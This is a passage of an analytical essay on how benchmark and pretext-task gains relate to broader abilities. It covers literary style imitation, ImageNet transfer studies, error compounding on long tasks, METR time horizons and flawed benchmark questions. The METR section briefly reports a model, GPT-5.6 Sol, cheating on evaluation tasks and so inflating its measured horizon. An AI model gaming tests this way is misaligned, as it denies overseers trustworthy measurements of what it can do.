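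Gemini got its result mostly by copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples. The same check on two groups of each person's own reviews found 58 identical sentences. An instruction not to copy reduced Gemini's count only to 690. A style score with no check for copying would have ranked Gemini as by far the best imitator.

The choice of program also matters. Gupta and Ishihara used one trained to tell authors apart, and it separated same-author from different-author pairs well. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that general-purpose programs for comparing texts separate such pairs only weakly. Their scores may reflect topic more than style.

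Simple prompts don't show the limit of what models can do. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues, who used more elaborate methods with open models and fooled authorship tests in up to 78% of their impersonation attempts.

### After training on an author's books

The strongest evidence that models can imitate literary style comes from an experiment with human readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, chose 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They hired 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs to write excerpts of up to 450 words in these authors' styles. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and details of what should happen in the scene.

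The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts and trained the model to write each one from a description of its content. The training data did not include the original test excerpts.

Readers compared one human and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which. When judging style, they also saw the author's original. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. The paper reports odds ratios, where a value above 1 favors AI. The percentages for fine-tuning come from the paper's statistical model, and those for prompting are calculated from the odds ratios in the same way.

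| Readers | AI method | Odds ratio for style | AI excerpt preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Prompting | 0.16 | about 29% |
| Trained writers | Fine-tuning | 8.16 | 74% |
| General public | Prompting | 1.06 | about 51% |
| General public | Fine-tuning | 16.65 | 80% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference. It also reduced from 97% to 3% the share of AI excerpts that the detector Pangram recognized. The fine-tuned models' output shared little wording with the originals, so large-scale copying is an unlikely explanation.

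Readers compared a model's imitation with a human writer's, so the result shows that fine-tuned models imitated these authors better than talented human writers did over about a page. It doesn't show that readers would mistake the excerpts for the authors' own work. The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is also imperfect, because the two conditions used different sets of authors and only GPT-4o was fine-tuned.

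GPT-4o had the same original pretraining in both conditions, so measuring its base perplexity would not have detected the change. But fine-tuning is next-token training on the author's prose, and it presumably lowered the loss on that author's writing. The researchers did not report this loss. If it did fall, the experiment is compatible with claim (a), that lower perplexity goes with more ability, as long as perplexity is measured on the relevant author's text.

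### Whether the ability is missing or suppressed

Prompted models might imitate a style badly because they never learned it well enough, or because post-training gave them habits that override it. Several results suggest that habits are the cause. Base models match human writing better than their instruction-tuned versions do. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, cliché density explained about 16% of the link between AI detection scores and experts' preferences when models were prompted, but almost none after they were fine-tuned.

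Fine-tuning was also brief compared with pretraining. It cost $25 to $276 per author, including $3 for generating text. At the assumed price, this paid for roughly 1 to 11 million tokens of training, and imitations were no better for authors with more text. So GPT-4o must have learned most of what it needed before fine-tuning. Pagan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their social media experiment, where fine-tuning mainly helped instruction-tuned models and made some base models easier to detect.

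These results don't isolate the effect of suppression, because fine-tuning both removes the model's old habits and teaches it the author's. A useful control would be to fine-tune GPT-4o on one novelist's books and ask it to imitate another novelist. If that worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on the imitated novelist's own books, the model's old habits would have been the main obstacle.

Some comparisons of base and post-trained models are less clear. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compares four pairs of models and finds no statistically significant increase in stylistic divergence after instruction tuning. It concludes that alignment training does not make the divergence worse. That conclusion is too strong, since the average divergence more than doubled in three of the four pairs. With so few models and such variable results, even a large effect could fail to reach significance.

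*Narrative Flattening* (2026) finds that OLMo's fiction loses variety across the stages of post-training, but its results for other models are mixed. On one collection of stories, the base version of a Qwen model had 82% as much stylistic variation as human writers, and the instruction-tuned version had 42%. On another collection, the instruction-tuned version had more variation than the base version, at 51% of the human level compared with 42%.

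Post-training can even improve a model's predictions of some stylistic patterns. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The chat version had a perplexity more than 4 points higher, but it was better at predicting 17 of the 26 kinds of text where the method found a difference, including a range of narrative styles.

Suppression probably explains much of assistants' generic prose and much of the experts' dislike of it. It can't explain everything, because classifiers still detected about three-quarters or more of the base models' social media replies.

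### Gradual or abrupt

No published study appears to compare stylistic imitation with loss across a range of models. Human judges rated versions of Meena with different perplexities, but they rated conversation, not style. Miralles-González and colleagues studied style, but they tested recognition rather than imitation and compared models by size. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* also compares models by size, and reports no significant correlation between size and stylistic divergence (ρ = 0.21, p = 0.49).

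The available evidence favors gradual improvement. Meena's ratings rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell, authorship recognition mostly improved steadily with size, and Branwen's share of usable poems was already rising within the GPT-2 family. The sharpest change, the reversal in expert preference, came from a different kind of training, so it doesn't support claim (b), that abilities appear abruptly as perplexity falls.

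The tests also leave out the steep fall in OpenAI's loss curve in 2026. GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in Gupta and Ishihara's comparison, came out just before the fall and had about the same loss as GPT-4. To find out whether such a fall improves imitation, researchers could have base-model checkpoints with different losses continue unpublished passages by many little-known authors. Blinded readers would compare each continuation with what the author wrote, and the researchers would plot how often readers mistook the model's text for the author's against each checkpoint's loss on those authors' other work.

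## ImageNet: did higher accuracy bring wider abilities?

Computer vision is a similar test of whether gains on a pretext task bring wider abilities. Researchers have been raising ImageNet scores for more than a decade, and many of the later gains were small improvements on already high scores.

### A thousand labels

ImageNet contains over 14 million photographs, which crowd workers sorted into more than 20,000 categories. An annual competition that began in 2010 used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million of the photographs. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winners' top-5 error rates, meaning the share of photographs for which none of the program's five guesses was the right label.

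| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A program using hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

A trained person gets about 5% of the images wrong. The classification contest ended in 2017, but researchers kept using the data. They now mostly report top-1 accuracy, the share of the 50,000 validation images on which a model's first guess matches the label. The best models reached about 83% in 2018 and 91% in 2022.

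A network that has learned to label photographs turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, just before it chooses a label. Researchers could freeze the network and train a simple classifier on these features for a new task, or fine-tune the whole network. They also built ImageNet networks into systems that draw boxes around objects (object detection) or assign every pixel to an object (segmentation).

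The competition spread methods as well as trained networks. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers adopted techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, because these techniques raised ImageNet scores. The advances behind a higher score could therefore improve performance on other tasks through better features or better designs.

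### Higher scores and better transfer

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested both routes. They applied 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, to 12 other sets of photographs, whose subjects included food, birds, cars, aircraft, textures, and indoor and outdoor scenes.

| How they used the network | Correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new tasks |
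|---|---|
| Frozen, with a simple classifier on its features | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned on the new task | 0.96 |
| Same design, trained from scratch on the new task | 0.55 |

The networks in the last row were not trained on ImageNet, so that row isolates the value of their design. Their correlation was 0.86 on the larger datasets, but on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 images it was only 0.29 and not statistically significant.

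Kornblith and colleagues calculated the correlations on log odds, the logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong one. On this scale, a one-point gain in accuracy counts for more when accuracy is close to 100%. Going from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.04, while going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them. The correlations also use averages over 12 tasks and, as with language models, averages are easier to predict than results on single tasks.

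This strongly supports the vision counterpart of claim (a), that a better pretext score goes with more ability, but the result depended on training every network in the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues used networks that others had trained, the correlation for frozen features was low and not significant. They traced this to four training choices, including dropout and label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of each label. Together, these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but they worsened the features enough to lower transfer accuracy by about as much as the gap between the worst and best of the 16 networks. Fine-tuning removed most of the difference.

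Fine-grained tasks were another exception. On a set of 196 car models, a network called Inception v4 scored 93.3% after ImageNet training and 92.7% without it. On 100 types of aircraft, the scores were 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet's training set contains more photographs of cars than the car dataset does, but it has only ten classes for them, such as "sports car". A network can do very well on those ten without learning to tell one year's model from the next. Better designs still scored higher on both tasks, so only the learned features failed to carry over.

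### The same test with new photographs

By 2019, researchers had been comparing their networks on the same validation images for years. If they kept changes that just happened to work on those images, the later gains might not carry over to other images.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a second test set. They collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded around the same time as the originals, and had crowd workers select them using the original instructions. Every model was less accurate on the new set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

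| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.07 to 1.19, so each point of accuracy gained on the old images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. If the late gains had been specific to the old images, the slope would have been below 1.

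The overall drop probably came from slightly harder photographs. When Recht and colleagues kept only the images that crowd workers had selected most often, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test. Engstrom and colleagues later attributed the drop to a statistical bias in how Recht's team matched new images to old ones.

Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of the straight line. Each network has a skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the network labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties have a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

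accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

This implies that if we apply the inverse of Φ to the accuracies on any two tests, the results lie on a straight line. The real results fit such a line even better than they fit the line above.

In the model, a gain at a high score could also be worth more. As an example, we can compare two harder tests with the same spread of difficulty. The quantity in parentheses is lower by 0.35 for one (about the shift that Recht and colleagues found) and by 1.5 for the other.

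| Gain on the easy test | Gain on the slightly harder test | Gain on the much harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 75% to 76% | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 95% to 96% | 1.7 points | 4.1 points |

Going from 95% to 96% takes more than three times as much extra skill as going from 75% to 76%, because only difficult images are left. That extra skill raises accuracy most on a task where the network is still wrong about half the time. This is a version of claim (c), that a given gain is worth more when the score is already good. The calculation assumes that the same skill determines the score on both tests. This is plausible for two sets of Flickr photographs with the same labels, but much less plausible for ImageNet and microscope slides.

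### Where transfer levels off

*Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) covered a much wider range of networks and tasks. It pooled more than 4,800 experiments that Google researchers had run for other purposes. The networks had been trained on either the full ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, or JFT, with 303 million images in 18,000 classes. Most of the analysis used frozen features and at most 25 examples per class of the new task.

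As pretraining accuracy rose, accuracy on most new tasks leveled off well below 100%. The researchers describe the best networks with

e_new = k × (e_pre)^α + e_IR

where e_pre is the error rate on the pretraining task, e_new is the error rate on the new one, and k and α are constants. The last term, e_IR, is the error that would remain even if the network made no mistakes in pretraining.

Suppose k = 1, α = 2 and e_IR = 0.10. Cutting the pretraining error from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the new error from 0.46 to 0.35, or 11 percentage points. Cutting it from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers the new error by only 5 points, and the new error can never fall below 0.10. With these numbers, claim (c) is backwards. If α were below 1, later gains would lower the new error more than earlier ones, but the flattening curves rule that out for tasks that saturate.

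Noise in the new task's labels doesn't fully explain the remaining error, because the error changed when the researchers used a different pretraining set or more examples. For tasks such as classifying tissue samples or satellite images of land, features from a middle layer worked as well as or better than those from the last layer. The upper layers had specialized in distinctions that these tasks don't need. Abnar and colleagues also improved results on some tasks by changing a setting on the network's final layer, even though the change lowered pretraining accuracy.

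When Abnar and colleagues varied only network size, amount of data or training time, the results for each task fell on a single curve, and pretraining accuracy almost entirely predicted accuracy on the new task. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. The curve could still flatten as pretraining accuracy rose. Abnar and colleagues suspect that Kornblith and colleagues saw no flattening because their networks covered a narrower range. The exact level at which each curve would end is less certain, since no network came close to perfect pretraining accuracy.

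### Photographs from outside the web

The choice of tasks could also explain the disagreement. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, point out that all 12 datasets in the earlier study came from the web, as ImageNet did. They fine-tuned 19 networks on six image datasets collected for practical purposes. The table covers the networks with at least 70% accuracy on ImageNet, and scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

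| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain for 10 more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in automatic wildlife cameras | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Melanoma in photographs of skin | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

The satellite result is weak evidence, because every network above 60% on ImageNet already scored over 98.5%. The eye disease result is stronger evidence, because networks with higher ImageNet accuracy didn't do better even though there was room to improve. The winner of a public competition on that dataset scored 0.936, where 1 is perfect agreement with doctors, and Fang and colleagues raised their own networks' scores by at least 0.03 with methods such as training on altered copies of the images.

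A narrow range of accuracies tends to weaken correlations, but it would not by itself make the gains so small. The training procedure doesn't explain the results either, since it reproduced the strong correlation on CIFAR-10, one of the earlier web datasets. Higher ImageNet accuracy helped most on microscope images, which look nothing like ImageNet, and hardly at all on ordinary photographs of leaves, so similarity to ImageNet doesn't fully explain the pattern.

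### What the last mistakes were

Some of the later gains on ImageNet came from predicting its labels better, which is not quite the same as recognizing what is in a photograph. The workers who originally labeled the images saw one proposed label at a time and said whether it fit. A photograph of a desk might therefore be labeled "computer mouse", "monitor" or "desk", depending on which search term had found it.

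Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, showed annotators up to eight possible labels at once and accepted every label that fit. Among the weaker half of their models, each point gained on the old labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones. Among the stronger half it was 0.51. Part of this decline arises because scores on the new labels are higher and have less room to rise, so relative error rates are a useful check:

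- From AlexNet to ResNet-50, errors fell by 45% on the old labels and 54% on the new ones.
- From ResNet-50 to NoisyStudent, the strongest single model, they fell by 51% and 45%.

The later gains did carry over less well, but by this measure the change is modest.

Models had also learned the labelers' habits. Photographs labeled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the official label about 30% of the time, but NoisyStudent matched it 71% of the time.

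Beyer and colleagues showed that some of the gains were limited to a particular labeling procedure, which is consistent with Recht's result. Recht and colleagues showed that the gains extended to new photographs, but their test set was labeled in the same way as the original, so a model that had learned the labelers' habits would benefit on both tests.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a 3-billion-parameter network, made on a subset of about 20,000 images with multiple accepted labels. Five reviewers decided that 298 of them were correct, unclear or the result of a bad label. They called about 40% of the rest "major", meaning that a person who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong.

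| What counts as an error | ViT-3B's error rate |
|---|---|
| Not matching the single original label (all 50,000 images) | 10.5% |
| Not matching any label that experts had accepted | 3.7% |
| The same, after the review | 2.1% |
| Major mistakes only | about 0.9% |

Less than a tenth of the apparent errors were serious. A model could therefore gain several points on the official score without making fewer obvious mistakes, and eliminating every obvious mistake could add less than one point.

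Vasudevan and colleagues measured major mistakes separately by collecting 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made one. Most models from AlexNet to the ResNets got 10 to 25 of these images right, even though their overall accuracy differed greatly. A version of the CoCa model with 91.0% accuracy on ImageNet got 42 right. Most of the progress on these images therefore came from the models with the highest overall accuracy, as claim (c) would predict. But the sample is small, and the reviewers found no statistical evidence that stronger models fix major mistakes before minor ones.

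In the newest relabeling, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) judged about 12% of the 50,000 original labels to be wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Of the other 48,114 images, 4,150 have a wrong label, so a model that always named something in the picture could score at most 91.4% on these images against the original labels.

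EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, scored 91.3%, partly by matching labels that were wrong. It also made mistakes on images with good labels, and the published accuracies imply that it matched the wrong label on at least 1,370 images, about a third of all the wrong labels. Presumably it had learned the same errors from the training images.

GPT-5.4, a general model that can answer questions about pictures in words, scored only 72.5% on the original labels. Correcting the labels raised its score by 5.1 points and EVA-02's by 0.05. On images that showed a single class and had the wrong original label, GPT-5.4 scored 46% and EVA-02 scored 36%. EVA-02 still leads by 14 points on the corrected labels, but ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure the many visual tasks that only GPT-5.4 can do.

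### ImageNet accuracy as a guide in 2025 and 2026

Volkov and colleagues note that top-1 accuracy is still the most commonly reported score in visual recognition. In recent comparisons, it predicts performance fairly well on similar tasks but poorly on different ones. *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (2026) reports that top-1 accuracy generally tracked performance on eight classification tasks, though the correlation was weak or negative for some.

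ImageNet accuracy stops predicting performance sooner on scientific images. *BioBench* (2025) compares 46 vision models on three ecology tasks, including identifying rare species and recognizing animal behavior in drone video. Higher ImageNet accuracy no longer predicted better results on these tasks among models that scored above about 75%.

The clearest recent case is in *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a large network that learned from images without labels. Its developers tested it during training by fitting a simple classifier to its features. ImageNet accuracy rose throughout, but segmentation got worse in the later part of training. Differences between models can't explain this, because it happened in a single training run. The features for each small patch had become too similar to the summary of the whole image, which helps to name the main object but makes its edges harder to find.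 The developers added a term to the training objective to keep the patch features distinct.

*What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) finds the same division in image generators that learn partly by matching another network's features. How well those features preserved a picture's layout predicted the generator's quality better than the other network's ImageNet accuracy did. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) reports rank correlations from −0.40 to 0.20 between ImageNet accuracy and performance in robot control, but it compared only four networks, too few to establish much.

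Agreement with human perception can also peak before accuracy does. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) compared networks' measures of how similar two pictures look with people's ratings. The networks that matched people best were fairly shallow or had stopped training early. More accurate networks matched people less well.

### From labels to text

Several of these findings have counterparts in language models. Networks with better pretext scores had better average results, but the link was weaker for single tasks and for tasks unlike the training data. Networks with nearly equal scores could differ greatly in the quality of their features, and Liu and colleagues later found the same for language models with equal loss.

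The leveling off is harder to apply to language models, because an ImageNet label contains so little information. Choosing one of 1,000 classes takes at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so the labels of all 1.2 million training images contain at most 12 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes. About 20 megabytes of English news articles contain as much information, at the 0.60 bits per byte that Greene measured for a Qwen3 model on news. A trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, is 200,000 times as much text. Much of the information in text is unpredictable detail that no model could use, but even a small usable share would far exceed what the labels provide.

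ImageNet's labels also omit most of what a picture shows. Once a network can tell that a photograph shows a pier, training on ImageNet doesn't reward it for counting the boats. A text that mentions the pier may also include how many boats there were, who owned them and why they stayed in harbor, and a language model's loss depends on how well it predicts all of this. Unlike ImageNet's labels, which include nothing like outlining a tumor, text also contains examples of many downstream tasks, such as translations and solved exercises, so predicting it well includes doing some of those tasks.

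Wrong labels have no exact equivalent in next-token prediction either, because the right answer is whatever the writer wrote, including any mistakes. A language model can still lower its loss by learning patterns that nobody cares about, such as the wording of copyright notices, much as EVA-02 learned the labelers' errors. But it can go on to learn other things from the same text, while an ImageNet network has nothing left to learn from the labels once it can predict them.

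Vision researchers eventually got around this limit by changing the pretext task. OpenAI's CLIP models learned to match images with text from the web. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned the larger CLIP model on their six practical datasets, and it beat all their ImageNet networks on four.

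## What a gain near the top of a benchmark is worth

Going from 98% to 99% on a test adds one right answer per hundred questions, and so does going from 50% to 51%. But the first gain halves the model's failures, while the second cuts them by only 2%. Claim (c), that a given gain is worth more when the score is already good, depends partly on whether the person using the model cares about the number of right answers added or the proportion of failures removed.

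Sometimes only the number of right answers matters. Suppose a company uses a model to sort 10,000 letters a day, and each misplaced letter costs a dollar to correct. A gain of one percentage point saves $100 a day, whether accuracy was low or high to begin with. The failure rate matters more if the company can stop checking letters once mistakes are rare enough, because it then saves the whole cost of checking. It also matters more when a job has many steps and one mistake ruins the result.

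### Small error rates and long tasks

As with strictly scored answers, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability p^n, if its errors are independent and can't be repaired. Setting p^n equal to a success rate s and solving for n gives

n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% success | Steps completed with 80% success |
|---|---|---|
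| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 98% | 34 | 11 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, −ln p almost equals the error rate, so the length at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length, however low the rate already is. Raising accuracy by half a percentage point adds 69 steps when it starts at 99%, but only about a hundredth of a step when it starts at 50%.

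Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* compares a gain near the top of a benchmark to one in chip manufacturing, where a wafer passes through hundreds or thousands of steps. With 1,000 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the usable share of the product from 36.8% to about 90%.

The formula also explains how progress on short tests can slow while the length of tasks a model can complete keeps growing steadily. To have a 50% chance of completing a task of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 steps, a model needs an accuracy per step of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% or 99%, respectively. The first doubling in length takes a gain of 21 percentage points and the last takes one, so anyone who looked only at the short test would think progress was ending.

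### An experiment with running totals

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how far real models follow this pattern. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and did not let them write out any reasoning.

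All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, though the researchers declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. A test of the first turn alone would have missed most of these differences.

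Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The model made more mistakes when the history contained more of them. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell when the history contained mistakes.

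The researchers' explanation is that next-token training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list of sums full of mistakes probably continues with more mistakes. If they are right, better prediction doesn't cure the problem and could make it worse.

One mistake makes the next more likely, so errors are not independent. This doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, because the history contains no mistakes until the first one. The effect matters for work that is still useful after an early mistake, such as a long report that somebody will edit.

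Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They did not refer to those answers in their written reasoning. Deleting the earlier turns from the prompt also helped models without this training.

Finally, the researchers gave 2025 frontier models many words in a single turn and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column is calculated from the formula.

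| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per addition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

On a test of 1,000 single additions, Gemini would make about two mistakes and GPT-5 probably none. Few people would pay attention to that gap, but it corresponds to an 18-fold difference in task length. These mistake counts are only rough estimates, because a reasoning model can check its work.

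An ordinary computer program could do this task perfectly, so the ability has little practical value. Sinha and colleagues consider improvement on the task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. Real tasks offer more ways to go wrong, but also more chances to notice and fix mistakes.

### Random slips and missing skills

A reader commenting on the Interconnects post asks what a 1% error rate consists of. The errors might be random, or 1% of the steps might be too hard for the model, either for many different reasons or because they all need one skill it lacks.

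The average number of steps a model completes before its first error is the same whether it makes errors at random or impossible steps are scattered at random through its tasks. At a 1% error rate, it completes half of all 69-step tasks either way. But if the errors are random, every task has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, and someone who can recognize a correct result will get one within five attempts 97% of the time. If 1% of steps are impossible, half of the tasks fail on every attempt.

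Repeated runs can distinguish these cases. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, and usually runs each task six times. If every task near a model's limit had a 50% chance of success, the model would pass all six runs on 1.6% of them and fail all six on another 1.6%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of such tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Failures seem to come from both random slips and missing skills, with missing skills causing a large share.

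A rise in average score from 98% to 99% can reflect either a new ability or greater reliability. If the model now solves a problem it used to fail every time, it has gained an ability, at least on that problem. If it used to solve every problem 98% of the time and now does so 99% of the time, it has become more reliable.

### The length of tasks that models complete

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its curve predicts a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works. In the original study, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

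In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) lists METR's horizon estimates for GPT-3.5 (about 30 seconds), GPT-4 (4 minutes) and o1 (40 minutes). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, twice GPT-5.2's horizon. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the horizon grew about ninetyfold, although OpenAI's loss hardly changed. Small gains in reliability can compound, letting models complete much longer tasks, but in this period the gains did not come from lower perplexity.

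The horizons also don't follow the simple formula. With a constant error rate, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time should be 3.1 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, whatever the error rate is. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of about five. We would expect a larger ratio if tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in horizons to models' ability to adapt to their mistakes, which the formula leaves out.

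The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but it rose steadily outside that range. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Most of o1's advance over GPT-4 falls within the range of 2 to 30 minutes.

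By spring 2026, the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the strongest models. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes a worse case from June, when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

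The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the growth rate is more certain than any single model's horizon, which a systematic error in the human times could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

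METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the newest models' horizon at about a work week and its doubling time at 3.6 months. Results were poorer where the work required judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

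Success on everyday work lags further behind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that horizons at 80% success estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times the one from inside Google. Part of such a gap can come from whose working time is measured. On METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code, and METR mostly times outsiders. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because the quality of the models' work also falls short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on its capabilities index.

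### Hard questions and broken ones

Late gains may also matter because the last questions a model fails are often the hardest, so solving them may show a new ability. But some questions remain unsolved because they contain errors. Lee reports that this is true of about 6.5% of MMLU questions, which makes it impossible to score much above 93% without cheating.

Broken questions make up a larger share of failures as scores rise. The last column gives the largest possible share, because it assumes that a model is marked wrong on every broken question.

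| Model | MMLU score | Failures per 100 questions | Share of failures on broken questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | 56.1 | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 13.6 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 11.3 | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 9.8 | 66% |

The ceiling can make a real gain look smaller than it is. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, failures fell by 13%. If 6.5 failures per hundred questions were unavoidable, avoidable failures fell from 4.8 to 3.3 per hundred, or by 31%. But a model can also gain points by matching the benchmark's wrong answers, as the best ImageNet networks did, so a score well above the ceiling would be suspicious.

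The makers of a test can influence which questions models solve last. Kwa and colleagues point out that the makers of HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and harder successor to MMLU, filtered out questions that the best models of the time could answer. The remaining questions are hard for those models in particular, and may not be hard for a person.

### Sampling error, leaked questions and tuning

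A small test can't measure a small gain. If a model has a true success rate of 95% and the test has 200 questions, the standard error of its score is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 0.015

or about 1.5 percentage points. Scores between 92% and 98% would be unsurprising. A second model that scores 96% has answered two more questions correctly. Suppose it solved four questions that the first model missed, and missed two that the first model solved. If the models were equally good and each disagreement were a coin toss, the second model would do at least this well about a third of the time. With separate sets of questions for the two models, it would take about 3,400 questions each for a gain from 95% to 96% to stand two standard errors clear of zero.

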